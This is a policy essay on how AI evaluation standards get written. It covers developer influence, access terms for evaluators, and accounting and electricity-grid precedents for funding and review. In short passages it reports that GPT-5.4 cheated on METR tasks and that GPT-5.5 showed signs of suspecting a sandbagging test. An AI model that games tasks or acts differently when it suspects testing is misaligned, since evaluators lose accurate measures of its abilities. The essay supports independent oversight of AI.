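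The FCA's solution is to keep a common minimum standard and let commercial schemes charge for premium services above it. This would work badly for AI evaluation. If developers could sell deeper access, the evaluators with the most money would see the most, and a developer could price an unwelcome investigation out of everyone's reach. Evaluators would depend on the minimum far more than third-party providers do in open banking, so a body that set it at five days of black-box access could not expect evaluators to buy the further access they needed.

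## Developers as the main source of technical content

Developers would probably write much of the technical content of AI evaluation standards, even where a trustee or public official can settle disputes over it. They know their own systems best and can afford to pay staff to draft. But they would also have to follow the standards, which gives them a reason to propose duties they already fulfil.

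### What developers know and can pay for

To write a clause on access to a model's raw reasoning, a standard-setting body has to find out where developers store the reasoning, which employees can read it, and what other secrets an evaluator would see in the same records. Outsiders mostly learn these things through access, which developers control.

Developers also learn early how to get the best out of a new model. An AI agent works through a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.5 model did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness used "compaction", which preserves the important information from earlier steps as a task gets longer. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated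 the model. If a standard had prescribed a harness without it, every evaluator who followed the standard would have done the same.

Security also depends on developers' inside knowledge. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends layered defences against insiders, cyberattacks and procedural weaknesses. A standard-setting body could adopt that advice without consulting any developer, but to decide whether an evaluator can safely read a particular model's activations, it would need to know how the developer has set up its servers and what an attacker could do from the evaluator's account.

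Developers can supply technical knowledge as finished documents. By August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, had published four technical reports on how companies assess and reduce the most serious risks of their models. A standard-setting body with a small budget would find it hard to ignore so much free material. Some public bodies also have instructions to work with industry. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

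Evaluators can write standards too, as they did with AEF-1, but the work takes time away from their evaluations.

### The first draft

Whoever writes the first draft of a standard chooses which subjects it covers. Other participants can object to a bad clause when they read it, but they may not notice that a subject has been left out, and if they do, they have to win support for adding it.

The voting rules can increase this advantage. Suppose an AI body had 26 directors and required a two-thirds majority to change a draft, the share the Financial Data Exchange requires to adopt a standard. If developers wrote the draft and set no minimum number of days, evaluators would need 18 votes to add one, and developers could block it with nine. If the body started from AEF-1 instead, developers would need 18 votes to remove its provisions on evaluation time.

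In 2025 developers had a chance to supply part of the first draft of a standard. NIST was planning a "zero draft" of a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI, which others would then develop through the international standards process, and it asked for comments on an outline. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) replied on 12 September, asking for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models.

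The Forum supported this with the reasonable argument that tests for a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays would be a poor guide to testing a general-purpose model. The X-ray program takes one kind of input and gives a narrow range of answers, so people can state in advance what to test, whereas a general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

It then listed its own four reports as sources for the appendix, singled out two, including the one on third-party assessments, and recommended that NIST "draw on these and similar emerging practices". It also wanted the result to go to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations.

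Only 39 days earlier, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) had described the same material more modestly, as mainly an account of approaches that member companies used or considered, "rather than prescribed standards". The Forum's request would have turned that account into guidance. Developers could then have followed the guidance without changing what they did, and called it best practice. For example, the report sets no minimum length for an evaluation, so SecureBio's four days with Astra would have been compatible with an appendix that copied the report.

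The Forum did not ask NIST to use only its reports, and an account of existing practice is a sensible place to start in a new field. But such an account covers only the access that developers have agreed to give, so someone else would have to add the forms of access that evaluators needed and developers refused.

In its outline, NIST planned a high-level framework without specific recommendations on methods or detailed technical requirements, because methods of testing AI were changing quickly. The Forum's appendix would have added some of that detail. It is unclear whether NIST accepted the request, so the comments are evidence only that the Forum tried to influence the standard.

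If NIST had refused the proposal, developers could still have made it again in the international committee, where OpenAI already takes part. NIST did not expect to maintain the document after handing it over, or to have more influence on the final standard than an ordinary contributor to a national delegation.

### Definitions

A standard's definitions determine which activities its other clauses cover. The Forum describes third-party assessments as a way "to confirm evaluations or claims on critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Three months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined them as evaluations "to confirm or provide additional evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations". The playbook of May 2026 uses nearly the same words. OpenAI helped found the Forum, so the phrase may have originated with either.

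Under all three versions, an assessment begins with a safety claim, usually made by the developer. An evaluator may want to examine something the developer has made no claim about, such as how its agents behave when only employees use them. A standard with this definition would let the developer argue that the request was out of scope. The Forum's report also leaves out wider auditing and regulatory compliance checks. That limit is fair for a technical report, but in a standard it would exclude much of the work that embedded evaluators now do.

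The Forum counts open-ended assessment, in which outsiders typically choose how to test the model, among its third-party methods. It adds that this work can also involve "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" of the teams that run the company's own tests. Such assessors can be useful, but if a standard adopted the passage unchanged, a developer could meet a requirement for third-party evaluation with its own employees.

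The Forum also asked NIST to say more about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Measuring marginal risk keeps evaluators from treating a model as dangerous for repeating information found in any library. But the result depends on which tools the model is compared with. Suppose each new model raises an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous task by three percentage points over the best tool already available, including earlier models. After ten releases the chance would have risen by 30 points, though each evaluation would have shown a rise of only three. A standard could avoid this by also requiring a comparison with the tools available on a fixed date or with tools that don't use AI, but a drafter who wanted each release to look safe would leave that requirement out.

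### Claims that a request is infeasible

An evaluator may ask to rerun a developer's own test to check it. The Forum supports this where possible and says that reruns often expose mistakes in how the developer ran the test. But it warns that perfect reproduction may be "infeasible" if it would reveal sensitive information, or if it depends on company secrets or on infrastructure that the developer can't share securely.

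Each of these can be a real obstacle, but a standard-setting body can't easily tell a real obstacle from one claimed for convenience. The evidence is inside the company, and the people who could judge it either work there or would need the disputed access to do so. "Infeasible" can also cover several different problems. A developer may have no technical means of granting a request, may have the means but think them unsafe, or may not want to spend two engineers' time on it. In the last case, the body could decide that the request justifies the engineers' time.

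A standard-setting body can best check a developer's claim that a form of access is infeasible by looking at whether any developer has already granted it. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo Research have used reasoning traces, its term for a model's raw reasoning, since GPT-5. Another developer could still argue that providing this access would be unsafe for its own systems, but it could hardly claim that no developer can provide it. The check works less well for white-box access to closed models, because the body might find no precedent.

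Independent research can help, although developers pay for some of it. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, 2026), a British defence and security think tank, compared forms of third-party access with the security risks they create, and proposed controls to strengthen access and a shared set of access tiers. Google supported the project, and the report states that its views are not necessarily Google's. There is no sign that the money changed the findings, but a standard-setting body that used the report to test a developer's security claim would want to know who paid for it.

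### Time in committee

Standards take shape over many meetings, and participants who miss them lose the chance to object. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine standards bodies and related groups that the company helped found or takes part in. They include the ISO and IEC committee, a consortium led by NIST, the Frontier Model Forum, and groups that work on internet protocols, secure logins and labelling AI-generated media.

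Some invented but modest figures illustrate the time required. If nine groups each met every two weeks, and each meeting took six hours including preparation, one person participating in all nine would spend 1,404 hours a year on them, or about 80% of a full-time job of 1,750 hours. For an evaluator with ten employees, that would be 8% of the organisation's working time. A large developer could assign several people to the work without delaying a product.

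Evaluators may also have to choose between testing a model and negotiating a clause in committee, because a meeting can fall within the few days they have with the model before its release. Developers can avoid this conflict by sending an employee who isn't working on the release.

The Appia Foundation shows who can commit staff to writing specifications. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced Appia on 17 June 2026. Appia will write specifications for checking whether AI models, systems and applications conform to standards. Nemko Digital, a testing and certification company and founding member, says that members write the specifications in working groups open to every member.

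The announcement names 13 members. Three, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, develop large AI models. The others include manufacturers, a payments company, and firms that assess or certify AI. The list has no nonprofit evaluator, consumer group or government institute. Under the CFPB's criteria, Appia would find it hard to show balance with this membership alone, because no participant represents the public interest. But the developers are a minority, and the manufacturers and the payments company both buy AI and sell products that use it, so they may want stricter tests than the developers do. The list doesn't show who drafts the text or how votes are shared.

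Company representatives are harder to count in JTC 21, the joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, that drafts standards to support the European Union's AI Act. Its experts join through national standards bodies, so anyone counting them would have to trace each person's employer and decide how to classify consultants, who may not name their clients, and academics whose research a company funds. Even a complete count would be a poor measure of influence, since some experts write whole sections and others rarely attend, and the national bodies cast the formal votes on European standards. The list of Appia's members therefore can't be used to infer the composition of JTC 21.

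### Four documents compared

If developers' influence matters, it should show in what they write, and four documents allow a rough test of this. Developers wrote two of them, the Forum's report and OpenAI's playbook. Evaluators wrote the third, AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Its current version dates from 4 December 2025, according to the bibliography of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Government institutes wrote the fourth, the guidance on automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) gives the guidance's publication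 date as 24 July 2026.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard's main terms. Some details may be SecureBio's own practice and stricter than the standard requires, so the table attributes them to SecureBio.

| | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to test | Developers choose when and how deeply to involve an assessor, who may then choose its own methods | The evaluator states which claim it is testing; OpenAI asks for at least a baseline run in its own harness, Codex | The evaluator chooses the methods | The evaluator defines the purpose and what it wants to measure |
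| Depth of access | Only the minimum information necessary; a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" | Reasoning traces where evaluators need them to assess deception, deliberate underperformance or awareness of being tested | A version close to the one due for release, and another without safety filters or safety training | No terms for access; evaluators should record whether safeguards were on |
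| Time | No minimum | No minimum; evaluators should report the time and computing they used | Evaluators disclose how long they had and whether it was enough; AEF-1 says that 20 business days or more are often necessary | No minimum |
| Who may publish | No rule; the Forum leaves ways of sharing findings to future work | No rule; a list of what reports should contain, subject to security and confidentiality | The evaluator publishes its own report; the developer may point out confidential business information but may not conceal poor results | No rule |

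The Forum and SecureBio differ most clearly over access to a version of the model without safety training, which SecureBio asks for every time and the Forum calls potentially helpful. Under the usual drafting rules for international standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A developer can't fail a conformance test for not providing something that is only described as potentially helpful, so the Forum's wording in a standard would let the developer decide whether to provide this version.

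They differ on publication in the same way. SecureBio keeps control of its analysis and write-up, discloses its funding, and publishes its own report where appropriate, so that readers don't have to rely on the company's account of its findings. The Forum wants assessments to document their methods and limits, but it describes good recommendations as those that can inform the developer's decisions, and it doesn't single out the public as an audience.

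Evaluators have interests as well. Longer access and control over the report make their work easier and more prominent, and they would rather have a developer explain a refusal than have to explain a request themselves. A standard written only by established evaluators might also set conditions that suit organisations like theirs and make it harder for new ones to enter. In its own text, however, SecureBio accepts the burdens of publishing corrections when it finds mistakes and refusing any payment that depends on its results.

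OpenAI's playbook divides duties differently. It lists six kinds of detail that future standards should require evaluators to report: the claim under test, the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities, and the checks on validity. A separate list describes the support OpenAI currently gives evaluators, but OpenAI does not propose that standards require other developers to do the same. Under a standard based on the first list, an evaluator could therefore be in breach for not reporting the system's settings, even if the developer had broken no rule by withholding them.

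### Agreement on methods

The four documents agree much more on how to test than on access. All four say evaluators should explain their methods and the limits of their results. OpenAI and the international network tell evaluators to check whether a model refused the tasks, had seen the questions in training, recognised that it was being tested, or found a way to score well without doing the work.

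OpenAI illustrates the last problem with METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR measures how long tasks would take a skilled person, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks. When METR stopped counting those as successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

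Some of OpenAI's advice would make its own models look more dangerous. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance in simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should call such a result a lower bound, and that a test that prevents a model from performing at its full ability has failed as a measurement. A developer that only wanted reassuring reports would prefer small budgets. Companies also have a commercial interest in showing customers how capable their models are, but the advice is sound whatever the motive.

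OpenAI also gives an example in which a model's reasoning made a good result less reassuring. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, against none of the comparison samples. Apollo could not have given readers this warning without seeing the reasoning.

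The Forum also acknowledges that safety training often changes a model only superficially, leaving harmful abilities within reach. This is a good argument for giving evaluators the version without safety training, but the Forum does not recommend that developers always provide it.

Each document suggests tools made by the organisations behind it. OpenAI suggests its open-source harness, Codex CLI, as one way to compare coding agents from different developers under the same conditions. A harness that a company built alongside its own models may suit them better than a rival's. The international network suggests Inspect and Moonshot, which come from participating public bodies in Britain and Singapore. This is less of a concern because those bodies don't sell competing models, but they too are inclined to recommend their own tools.

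### What the comparison can't separate

The documents differ in purpose as well as authorship, which confounds the comparison. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work, while OpenAI wrote mainly about reports and the international network wrote about automated tests. A document on test methods may omit access simply because it covers a different subject.

The international network's guidance is the strongest reason for caution, because governments wrote it and it still contains no more on access or publication than OpenAI's playbook. It covers only evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading, and leaves out attacks on safeguards, most problems specific to testing agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could do much of the work it describes on a public product, without special access.

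Developers may have influenced this guidance too. In December 2025 CAISI hosted members of the network and industry representatives in San Diego to discuss best practice in automated evaluation. The meeting gave companies a chance to contribute, but it does not show that they persuaded the institutes to leave anything out. The institutes may have had their own reasons to avoid the subject, since some depend on developers' consent to test unreleased models.

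UK AISI reports that participants at a network meeting saw a conflict between being open about methods and avoiding the risk of helping others reproduce dangerous capabilities. They left open what evaluators should share. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, has since proposed general principles in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The principles cover what evaluators should disclose, but not whether developers can prevent disclosure.

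Public guidance can depend on developers even when they did not draft it. For example, the network advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's reported scores, or with other published results, and to investigate any large difference, because the company running the model for them may serve a faulty or weakened version by mistake. For an unreleased model, the developer's score may be the only one available. If a fault in the developer's test made that score too low, an evaluator whose test has the same fault will get a similar score and see no reason to investigate.

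There is reasonably good evidence that authorship affects provisions on access and publication. The Forum and the evaluators both write about these subjects, but they give developers very different amounts of discretion. The effect on measurement is slight. Four documents can't show how large the effect would be in a finished standard, after other participants had changed the draft.

### Supplying content without controlling it

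A standard written without developers could easily be worse. Evaluators might ask for a copy of the weights when they could answer the same question through a secured connection to the model, with less risk of theft. They might prescribe a test harness that soon understates what new models can do, or require a developer to keep an old version running in a form that its servers no longer support. Such clauses would give developers good grounds to object to the whole standard, and a regulator would find the standard hard to enforce.

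Developers can supply technical facts without deciding what the standard should require. An engineer might tell a standard-setting body that evaluators could read a model's activations through either the developer's ordinary research tools or a separate secured system, and explain how long each would take to prepare and what might leak. The body could then choose the separate system, even if the developer would have preferred to offer neither. In Britain, the implementation trustee could similarly impose a decision on the banks, although they knew their own computer systems better than he did.

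The distinction is only useful if the body can judge what the engineer says. If nobody else involved has worked with such systems, the body has to accept the engineer's list of options, and a developer could leave out the option it likes least. The body would need its own technical staff, evaluators who have had deep access elsewhere, or engineers from a competing developer. The competitor might expose an exaggerated objection, but it might also keep quiet because it would have to grant the same access.

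People outside the developers can already write a good part of the standard. Charnock, Tlaie and three colleagues, who work at research organisations and a university, produced a taxonomy whose lists of model functions and documents are far more specific than anything in the Forum's report. They first listed what different tests require, then considered the security risks. A body that started from such a list would ask developers how to provide each item safely, whereas if it started from the Forum's report, evaluators would have to ask for each item that developers had left out.

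The outsiders' list would still have gaps. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to foresee every form of access an evaluator will need, even for a single evaluation. Some gaps will be internal tools that only the developer's employees know about, so the standard-setting body would have to ask developers about these tools and have someone outside the company check the answers.

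## Voting, funding and regulatory review as limits on developers' influence

A standard-setting body that depends on developers for technical facts can still limit their power over its standards by capping their votes. A legislature can also fund the body with money that developers can't withhold, and have a regulator review the standards. Each safeguard limits a different form of influence, but developers could still write the first draft, and the body would still need another way to check whether a developer's account of its own systems is true.

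### Votes

If a body has 15 seats and needs 10 votes to adopt or amend a text, six votes can block the adoption or amendment, because they leave at most nine in favour.

| | Nine developers, six others | Five developers, ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Can developers pass a text alone? | No, they need one ally | No, they need five allies |
| Can developers block a text alone? | Yes, with three votes to spare | No, they need one ally |
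| Can the others pass a text alone? | No, they need four developers | Yes, if all ten vote for it |
| Can the others block a text alone? | Yes, if all six vote against it | Yes, with four votes to spare |

Developers hold nine seats, enough to win every vote under a simple majority. Under the ten-vote rule, they need one other member's support to pass a text, but they can still block any text they dislike. The six other members can also block a text together, but they gain less from doing so because a failed vote leaves evaluators relying on private contracts.

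Giving developers five of the 15 seats closes both routes. This split would also fit the CFPB's balance criterion better, since no single interest could dominate. But the ten other members can overrule the developers only if all of them attend and vote the same way. An evaluator that hopes for another invitation, or a consulting firm that resells a developer's products, could cast the sixth blocking vote.

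Neither split changes who writes the draft. A developer's engineer might draft the clause on a model's raw reasoning and offer evaluators "summaries" of it. If nobody else in the room knows that the company keeps the full text, the clause may pass unanimously under either split. If somebody does know and proposes an amendment, it needs ten votes. The body with five developers can reach ten if all the outsiders agree, while the body with nine needs at least four developers to support the change. To get a draft that developers didn't write, the body would have to pay evaluators or its own staff to write one.

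### A compulsory fee for accounting standards

American accounting has a legal mechanism for paying such a staff. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting rules that listed companies follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, has treated those rules as authoritative since 1973. Congress wrote the arrangement into law in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recalls that Enron's auditor had been earning millions in consulting fees from the company while checking its accounts.

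The act lets the SEC recognise a private body's accounting principles as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain criteria. Most of its trustees must have had no association with an accounting firm for at least two years. It must have procedures for considering changes promptly and deciding by majority vote, and must keep its standards current. It must also be funded as the act prescribes, whereas none of the CFPB's five criteria covers funding. The SEC (2003) found in April that FASB and its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, met the criteria. It recognised FASB before the new funding had begun, expecting that it would.

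An annual "accounting support fee" funds the body. According to the SEC, companies that issue securities must each pay a share, and the total may not exceed the body's "recoverable budget expenses". The SEC checks the fee against the budget, and did so again for 2025.

The fee stopped accounting firms and listed companies from using the threat of withholding money to influence FASB. The foundation has told the SEC (2024) that neither it nor FASB accepts contributions from the accounting profession, and a listed company has to pay its share of the fee even if it opposes a draft standard. The fee also pays for expertise. In 2003 FASB had seven members, all full-time employees with experience in accounting and financial reporting, who could judge a company's technical argument without relying on another company to explain it.

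The fee that funds FASB did not make it independent of the government. The SEC expects FASB's parent foundation to discuss appointments with it and consider its views. It also expects FASB to deal in good time with questions the SEC considers urgent. The SEC can still set accounting standards itself, but says it does not dictate the outcome of FASB's projects, provided that the conclusions protect investors. The White House budget office has decided that automatic federal spending cuts apply to FASB's use of the 2024 fee, although companies pay it.

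The regulated industry still took part in technical work after the fee was introduced. When a new kind of transaction raises an accounting question, FASB can refer it to its Emerging Issues Task Force. In 2003 the task force had about 13 part-time, generally unpaid members, including accounting firm partners, business executives, analysts and academics. People from the industry therefore helped write many of the detailed answers, but companies could rely on an answer only once FASB's full-time members had ratified it.

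An AI law would need to change one detail, the rule on trustees. That rule keeps accounting firms from holding a majority but does not exclude executives of the companies that have to follow the standards. AI developers are the equivalent of those companies, so if Congress only replaced "accounting firm" with "evaluator", developers could fill the board of trustees.

### Pooled funds for AI assessments

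Most proposals for pooled AI funding would pay evaluators, not the people who write standards. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the audit fees of large listed companies. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with one company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

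Caroline Siegel-Singh's proposal for a common pool differs mainly in having governments pay in alongside companies. Koivula and Tlaie would add only philanthropic money to the companies' contributions, and would have the Frontier Model Forum bring the founders together and supply the first capital. Relying on the Forum might get the fund started quickly, but would also let developers shape its first rules. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to direct payment but don't settle on one. They also call for AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund a separate check on audit quality. Insurers are a useful addition because they lose money if an audit misses a danger.

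The main weakness of Koivula and Tlaie's fund is that contributions would be voluntary. A developer could leave the fund after a damaging report, whereas a listed company can't withhold its accounting support fee. The fund would have only a handful of contributors, and the largest might pay five times as much as the smallest, so one departure could force it to cancel evaluations. A compulsory levy would prevent this, and it need not fall on developers. Federal law, for example, has the body that writes American electricity standards allocate its charges among end users.

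The fund would also make some decisions that belong in a standard. Koivula and Tlaie want it to define who qualifies as an independent assessor and to keep a list of approved methods, drawing on advice from industry, academia and nonprofits. If developers persuaded the administrator to leave fine-tuning off that list, they could keep evaluators from using it without refusing a request. The administrator would therefore need limits on developers' influence much like those of a standard-setting body.

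None of these proposals includes money for evaluators to draft clauses and attend committees, though this would cost comparatively little. A body with seven full-time members and 20 technical staff would need $10.8 million a year, assuming an average cost of $400,000 per person. That is close to the smallest contribution Koivula and Tlaie expect from a single company.

### Federal review of electricity standards

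American electricity regulation gives the industry a larger role in writing its own rules than accounting regulation does, and gives a regulator the power to review them. In 2005 Congress allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Industry teams draft NERC's standards, and a ballot pool of utilities and other interested parties votes on them.

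The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, requires every standard to go to FERC before it takes effect. FERC then has three options.

- It can approve the standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest.
- It must send back any standard that it disapproves in whole or in part.
- It can order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter", and set a deadline.

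FERC cannot write the standard itself, and it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. But the law forbids it to defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. That exception would be worth copying for AI, because a security clause that only the richest developers or the largest auditing firms could satisfy might look like a technical matter. The regulator should not have to defer to the drafters on how such a clause affects competition.

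FERC's power to order changes to a standard was limited by the ballot needed to approve them. In 2007 it told NERC to amend a standard on the capacity of grid equipment. Owners would have to identify the component that limited each facility and, for critical facilities, how much the capacity would rise without that limit. Some companies objected that this served commerce and had little to do with reliability. FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration, and Denying Request* (2010) reports that a draft won 70.01% of the vote, weighted by industry segment, in November 2008, above the two-thirds required. Negative comments triggered a second ballot, in which support fell to 57.37% and the draft failed. NERC then started again without the disputed requirement.

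About 43% of the weighted vote had been enough to defeat a federal order. According to *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an article by a lawyer who has represented utilities, FERC also found that NERC had carried out other directives too slowly or not at all. In March 2010 FERC told NERC to change its rules so that a ballot could no longer prevent NERC from answering a directive. NERC and the industry protested that FERC wanted to dictate the content of standards. FERC replied that NERC had to submit something, but could propose a different solution if it was equally effective and efficient.

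Section 321 of NERC's rules now lets the board of trustees intervene when a ballot fails on a standard that FERC has ordered. The board first used this power in 2024.

### An ordered standard, from 2023 to 2026

Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output. When the grid's voltage or frequency briefly goes out of range, some of these plants cut their output or disconnect, which can make the disturbance worse. FERC ordered NERC to write a standard, named PRC-029-1, requiring these plants to "ride through" such events.

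| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October 2023 | FERC orders the standard, with a deadline of 4 November 2024 |
| 12 August 2024 | The third ballot closes, and the draft fails again |
| 15 August 2024 | NERC's board uses Section 321 |
| 4–5 September 2024 | NERC holds a technical conference with manufacturers and plant owners |
| 4 November 2024 | NERC files a revised standard with FERC |
| 24 July 2025 | FERC approves it and orders further work |
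| July 2026 | A revised version, PRC-029-2, wins 88.12% in a ballot |

NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* shows that the board acted because the failed ballots had made it doubtful that NERC would meet FERC's deadline. Under Section 321, NERC had 45 days to revise the text and put it to another vote, and the board could consider adopting it with 60% support instead of two-thirds.

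The main dispute was about frequency. The failed draft required plants to tolerate wider frequency swings than IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary engineering standard. Manufacturers said the hardware in many existing plants could not do this. At the conference, one speaker estimated that plants totalling about 20 gigawatts of capacity would fail. NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024) reports that NERC asked for written evidence on the claim and received 21 comments, six of them from manufacturers. NERC also had data from an earlier industry alert, which showed that about twice as many plants would fail the draft as would fail the IEEE limits.

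NERC then adopted the IEEE limits and let owners of existing plants claim exemptions for documented hardware problems. This was a concession to the industry, because FERC's original order had mentioned exemptions only for voltage. In a poll at the conference, 64% of those voting wanted to keep an older, less demanding standard for existing plants, but NERC declined because manufacturers had already designed most plants to meet the IEEE limits.

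The final text therefore stayed close to what manufacturers already built. This is what one would expect if the regulated industry supplies the technical facts, but it doesn't prove that the industry misled anyone. NERC acknowledged that nobody had studied the benefits of the wider limits, while the harm of forcing many plants off the grid for refitting was obvious. The looser limits may have been the better choice.

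In *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), FERC approved the standard but told NERC to clarify what evidence an owner needed for an exemption, which the vote had not settled. FERC also asked for a report on how the exemptions affected reliability, and told NERC to consider two further requests for exceptions. The New York State Reliability Council voted against the revision that followed, but the revision passed easily, according to the council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026).

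Without FERC's order and the intervention of NERC's board, the industry's failed ballots could have left the grid with no such standard in 2024. The board stepped in again to meet FERC's deadline of 27 March 2025, after a standard on protecting power plants in cold weather won only 44.54% of the vote. NERC has also changed its rules so that the board can start work on a standard itself, according to a 2023 NERC filing.

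An AI regulator could use the same power on subjects that developers preferred to leave out, such as models that only their own staff use. It could also make a voluntary commitment binding. NERC had already planned to file its first standards for data centres and other large computing loads by the end of 2026. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on 16 July, made 31 December a binding deadline because FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

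The process is slow, though. PRC-029-1 took 21 months from FERC's order to its approval, and an AI developer can release several models in that time. MRO's *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (2026) describes NERC's plans to shorten the process with simpler ballots and a faster route for urgent standards. An AI body would probably need a faster route from the start.

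### Checking claims of infeasibility

FERC's staff joined the discussions after the 2024 conference, when NERC was deciding how to revise the standard. An AI regulator would need staff who could join similar discussions and test a developer's claim that it couldn't provide some form of access. Testing such claims addresses the knowledge gap more directly than votes or fees do.

Electricity regulation also offers a procedure for handling exceptions. Some of NERC's cybersecurity standards require things that old equipment can't do. Since 2008, FERC has required companies that want an exception to justify it, propose another form of protection, plan how to end their need for the exception, and wait for approval. NERC proposed to replace this procedure with the words "per system capability". A company would decide for itself whether its system could comply, choose its own alternative, keep a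 record, and defend the decision if an inspector later asked.

In March, FERC (2026) approved the new standards but objected that the exception left it without meaningful oversight. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, require companies to report every use of the exception, and send FERC anonymous totals each year. FERC did not require advance approval, which is a workable compromise for equipment in hundreds of companies, where approving each case takes time and the totals can reveal a pattern.

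AI evaluation has fewer cases, and each matters more. A developer that says it can't show evaluators a model's raw reasoning could be required to report which system prevents this, what it offers instead and when it expects to remove the obstacle. With so few cases, a regulator could examine every such report before the evaluation began. Anonymous totals would be less useful, since with five developers most readers could guess which one had refused. The regulator would do better to publish the developer's name and keep only the technical details secret.

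Under PRC-029-1, the enforcement authority grants an exemption only after accepting that the owner has supplied all the required documents, but those documents may still contain false claims. The standard also lets owners withhold a manufacturer's secrets from everyone except that authority. An AI regulator could likewise receive information that developers won't show to competitors or evaluators. Its engineers should then be able to check developers' claims by asking for a demonstration or by logging in and testing the system themselves.

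Hiring these engineers would be hard. Many of the people who understand developers' systems work for those developers and may hold shares in them. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for auditors who move from companies to audit work or from audit work to companies. Applying the same rule to public staff would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also shrink the pool of recruits and leave their knowledge a little out of date. A regulator might accept shorter waits for recruits who would not check their former employers' claims.

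### Published reasons and named authors

NERC's account of PRC-029-1 is a good example of how a standard-setting body can explain what it rejected, so that readers can judge its reasons. Commenters had proposed ten alternative definitions of "ride-through", and NERC put four versions to a poll at the conference. One version won 68%, but NERC adapted another that won 16%, explaining that phrases in the favourite, such as "defined limits", were too unclear for use in several standards.

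An AI body could publish a similar record. If it rejected a minimum access period of 20 business days because developers called it unworkable, it would have to say so and cite their evidence. Evaluators could then raise the proposal again as soon as any developer granted 20 days without trouble. The duty to give reasons would help less when the reason was a trade secret. It also wouldn't cover subjects that nobody had proposed, which is where the author of a first draft has the most influence.

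The body could also record who wrote each clause, who proposed each change and who employed them. FERC already names objectors in its decisions, which lets readers weigh each argument against the interests of whoever made it. In its approval of PRC-029-1, for example, FERC reports that the wind developer Ørsted wanted the standard sent back because it might delay or stop projects, while Louisiana's utility regulator worried that the exemptions favoured existing plants at the expense of reliability.

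Recording who proposed each clause would let people measure developers' influence, for instance by counting how many of their clauses survived to the final text. But some people might speak less freely, which is why the CFPB let bodies conceal who had said what. A developer could also hide its role by having a friendly consultant propose its wording. Overworked evaluators would mainly use the record to decide which pages to read first.

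### A default text

A regulator could also write a default standard that would apply if the body failed to agree by a certain date, which would take away most of what developers gain by blocking agreement. The SEC keeps the right to set accounting standards itself, and Britain's trustee could impose a decision on the banks, but FERC cannot write a default standard.

In the 15-seat body with nine developers, a draft might give evaluators at least 15 days. Without a default, developers who want no minimum can get their way by blocking the draft. If the default is 20 days, blocking the draft would raise the minimum by five days, so developers should prefer the draft. But the six other members can also block it, and they would prefer the default. When the two sides disagree only about the number of days, the default becomes the standard.

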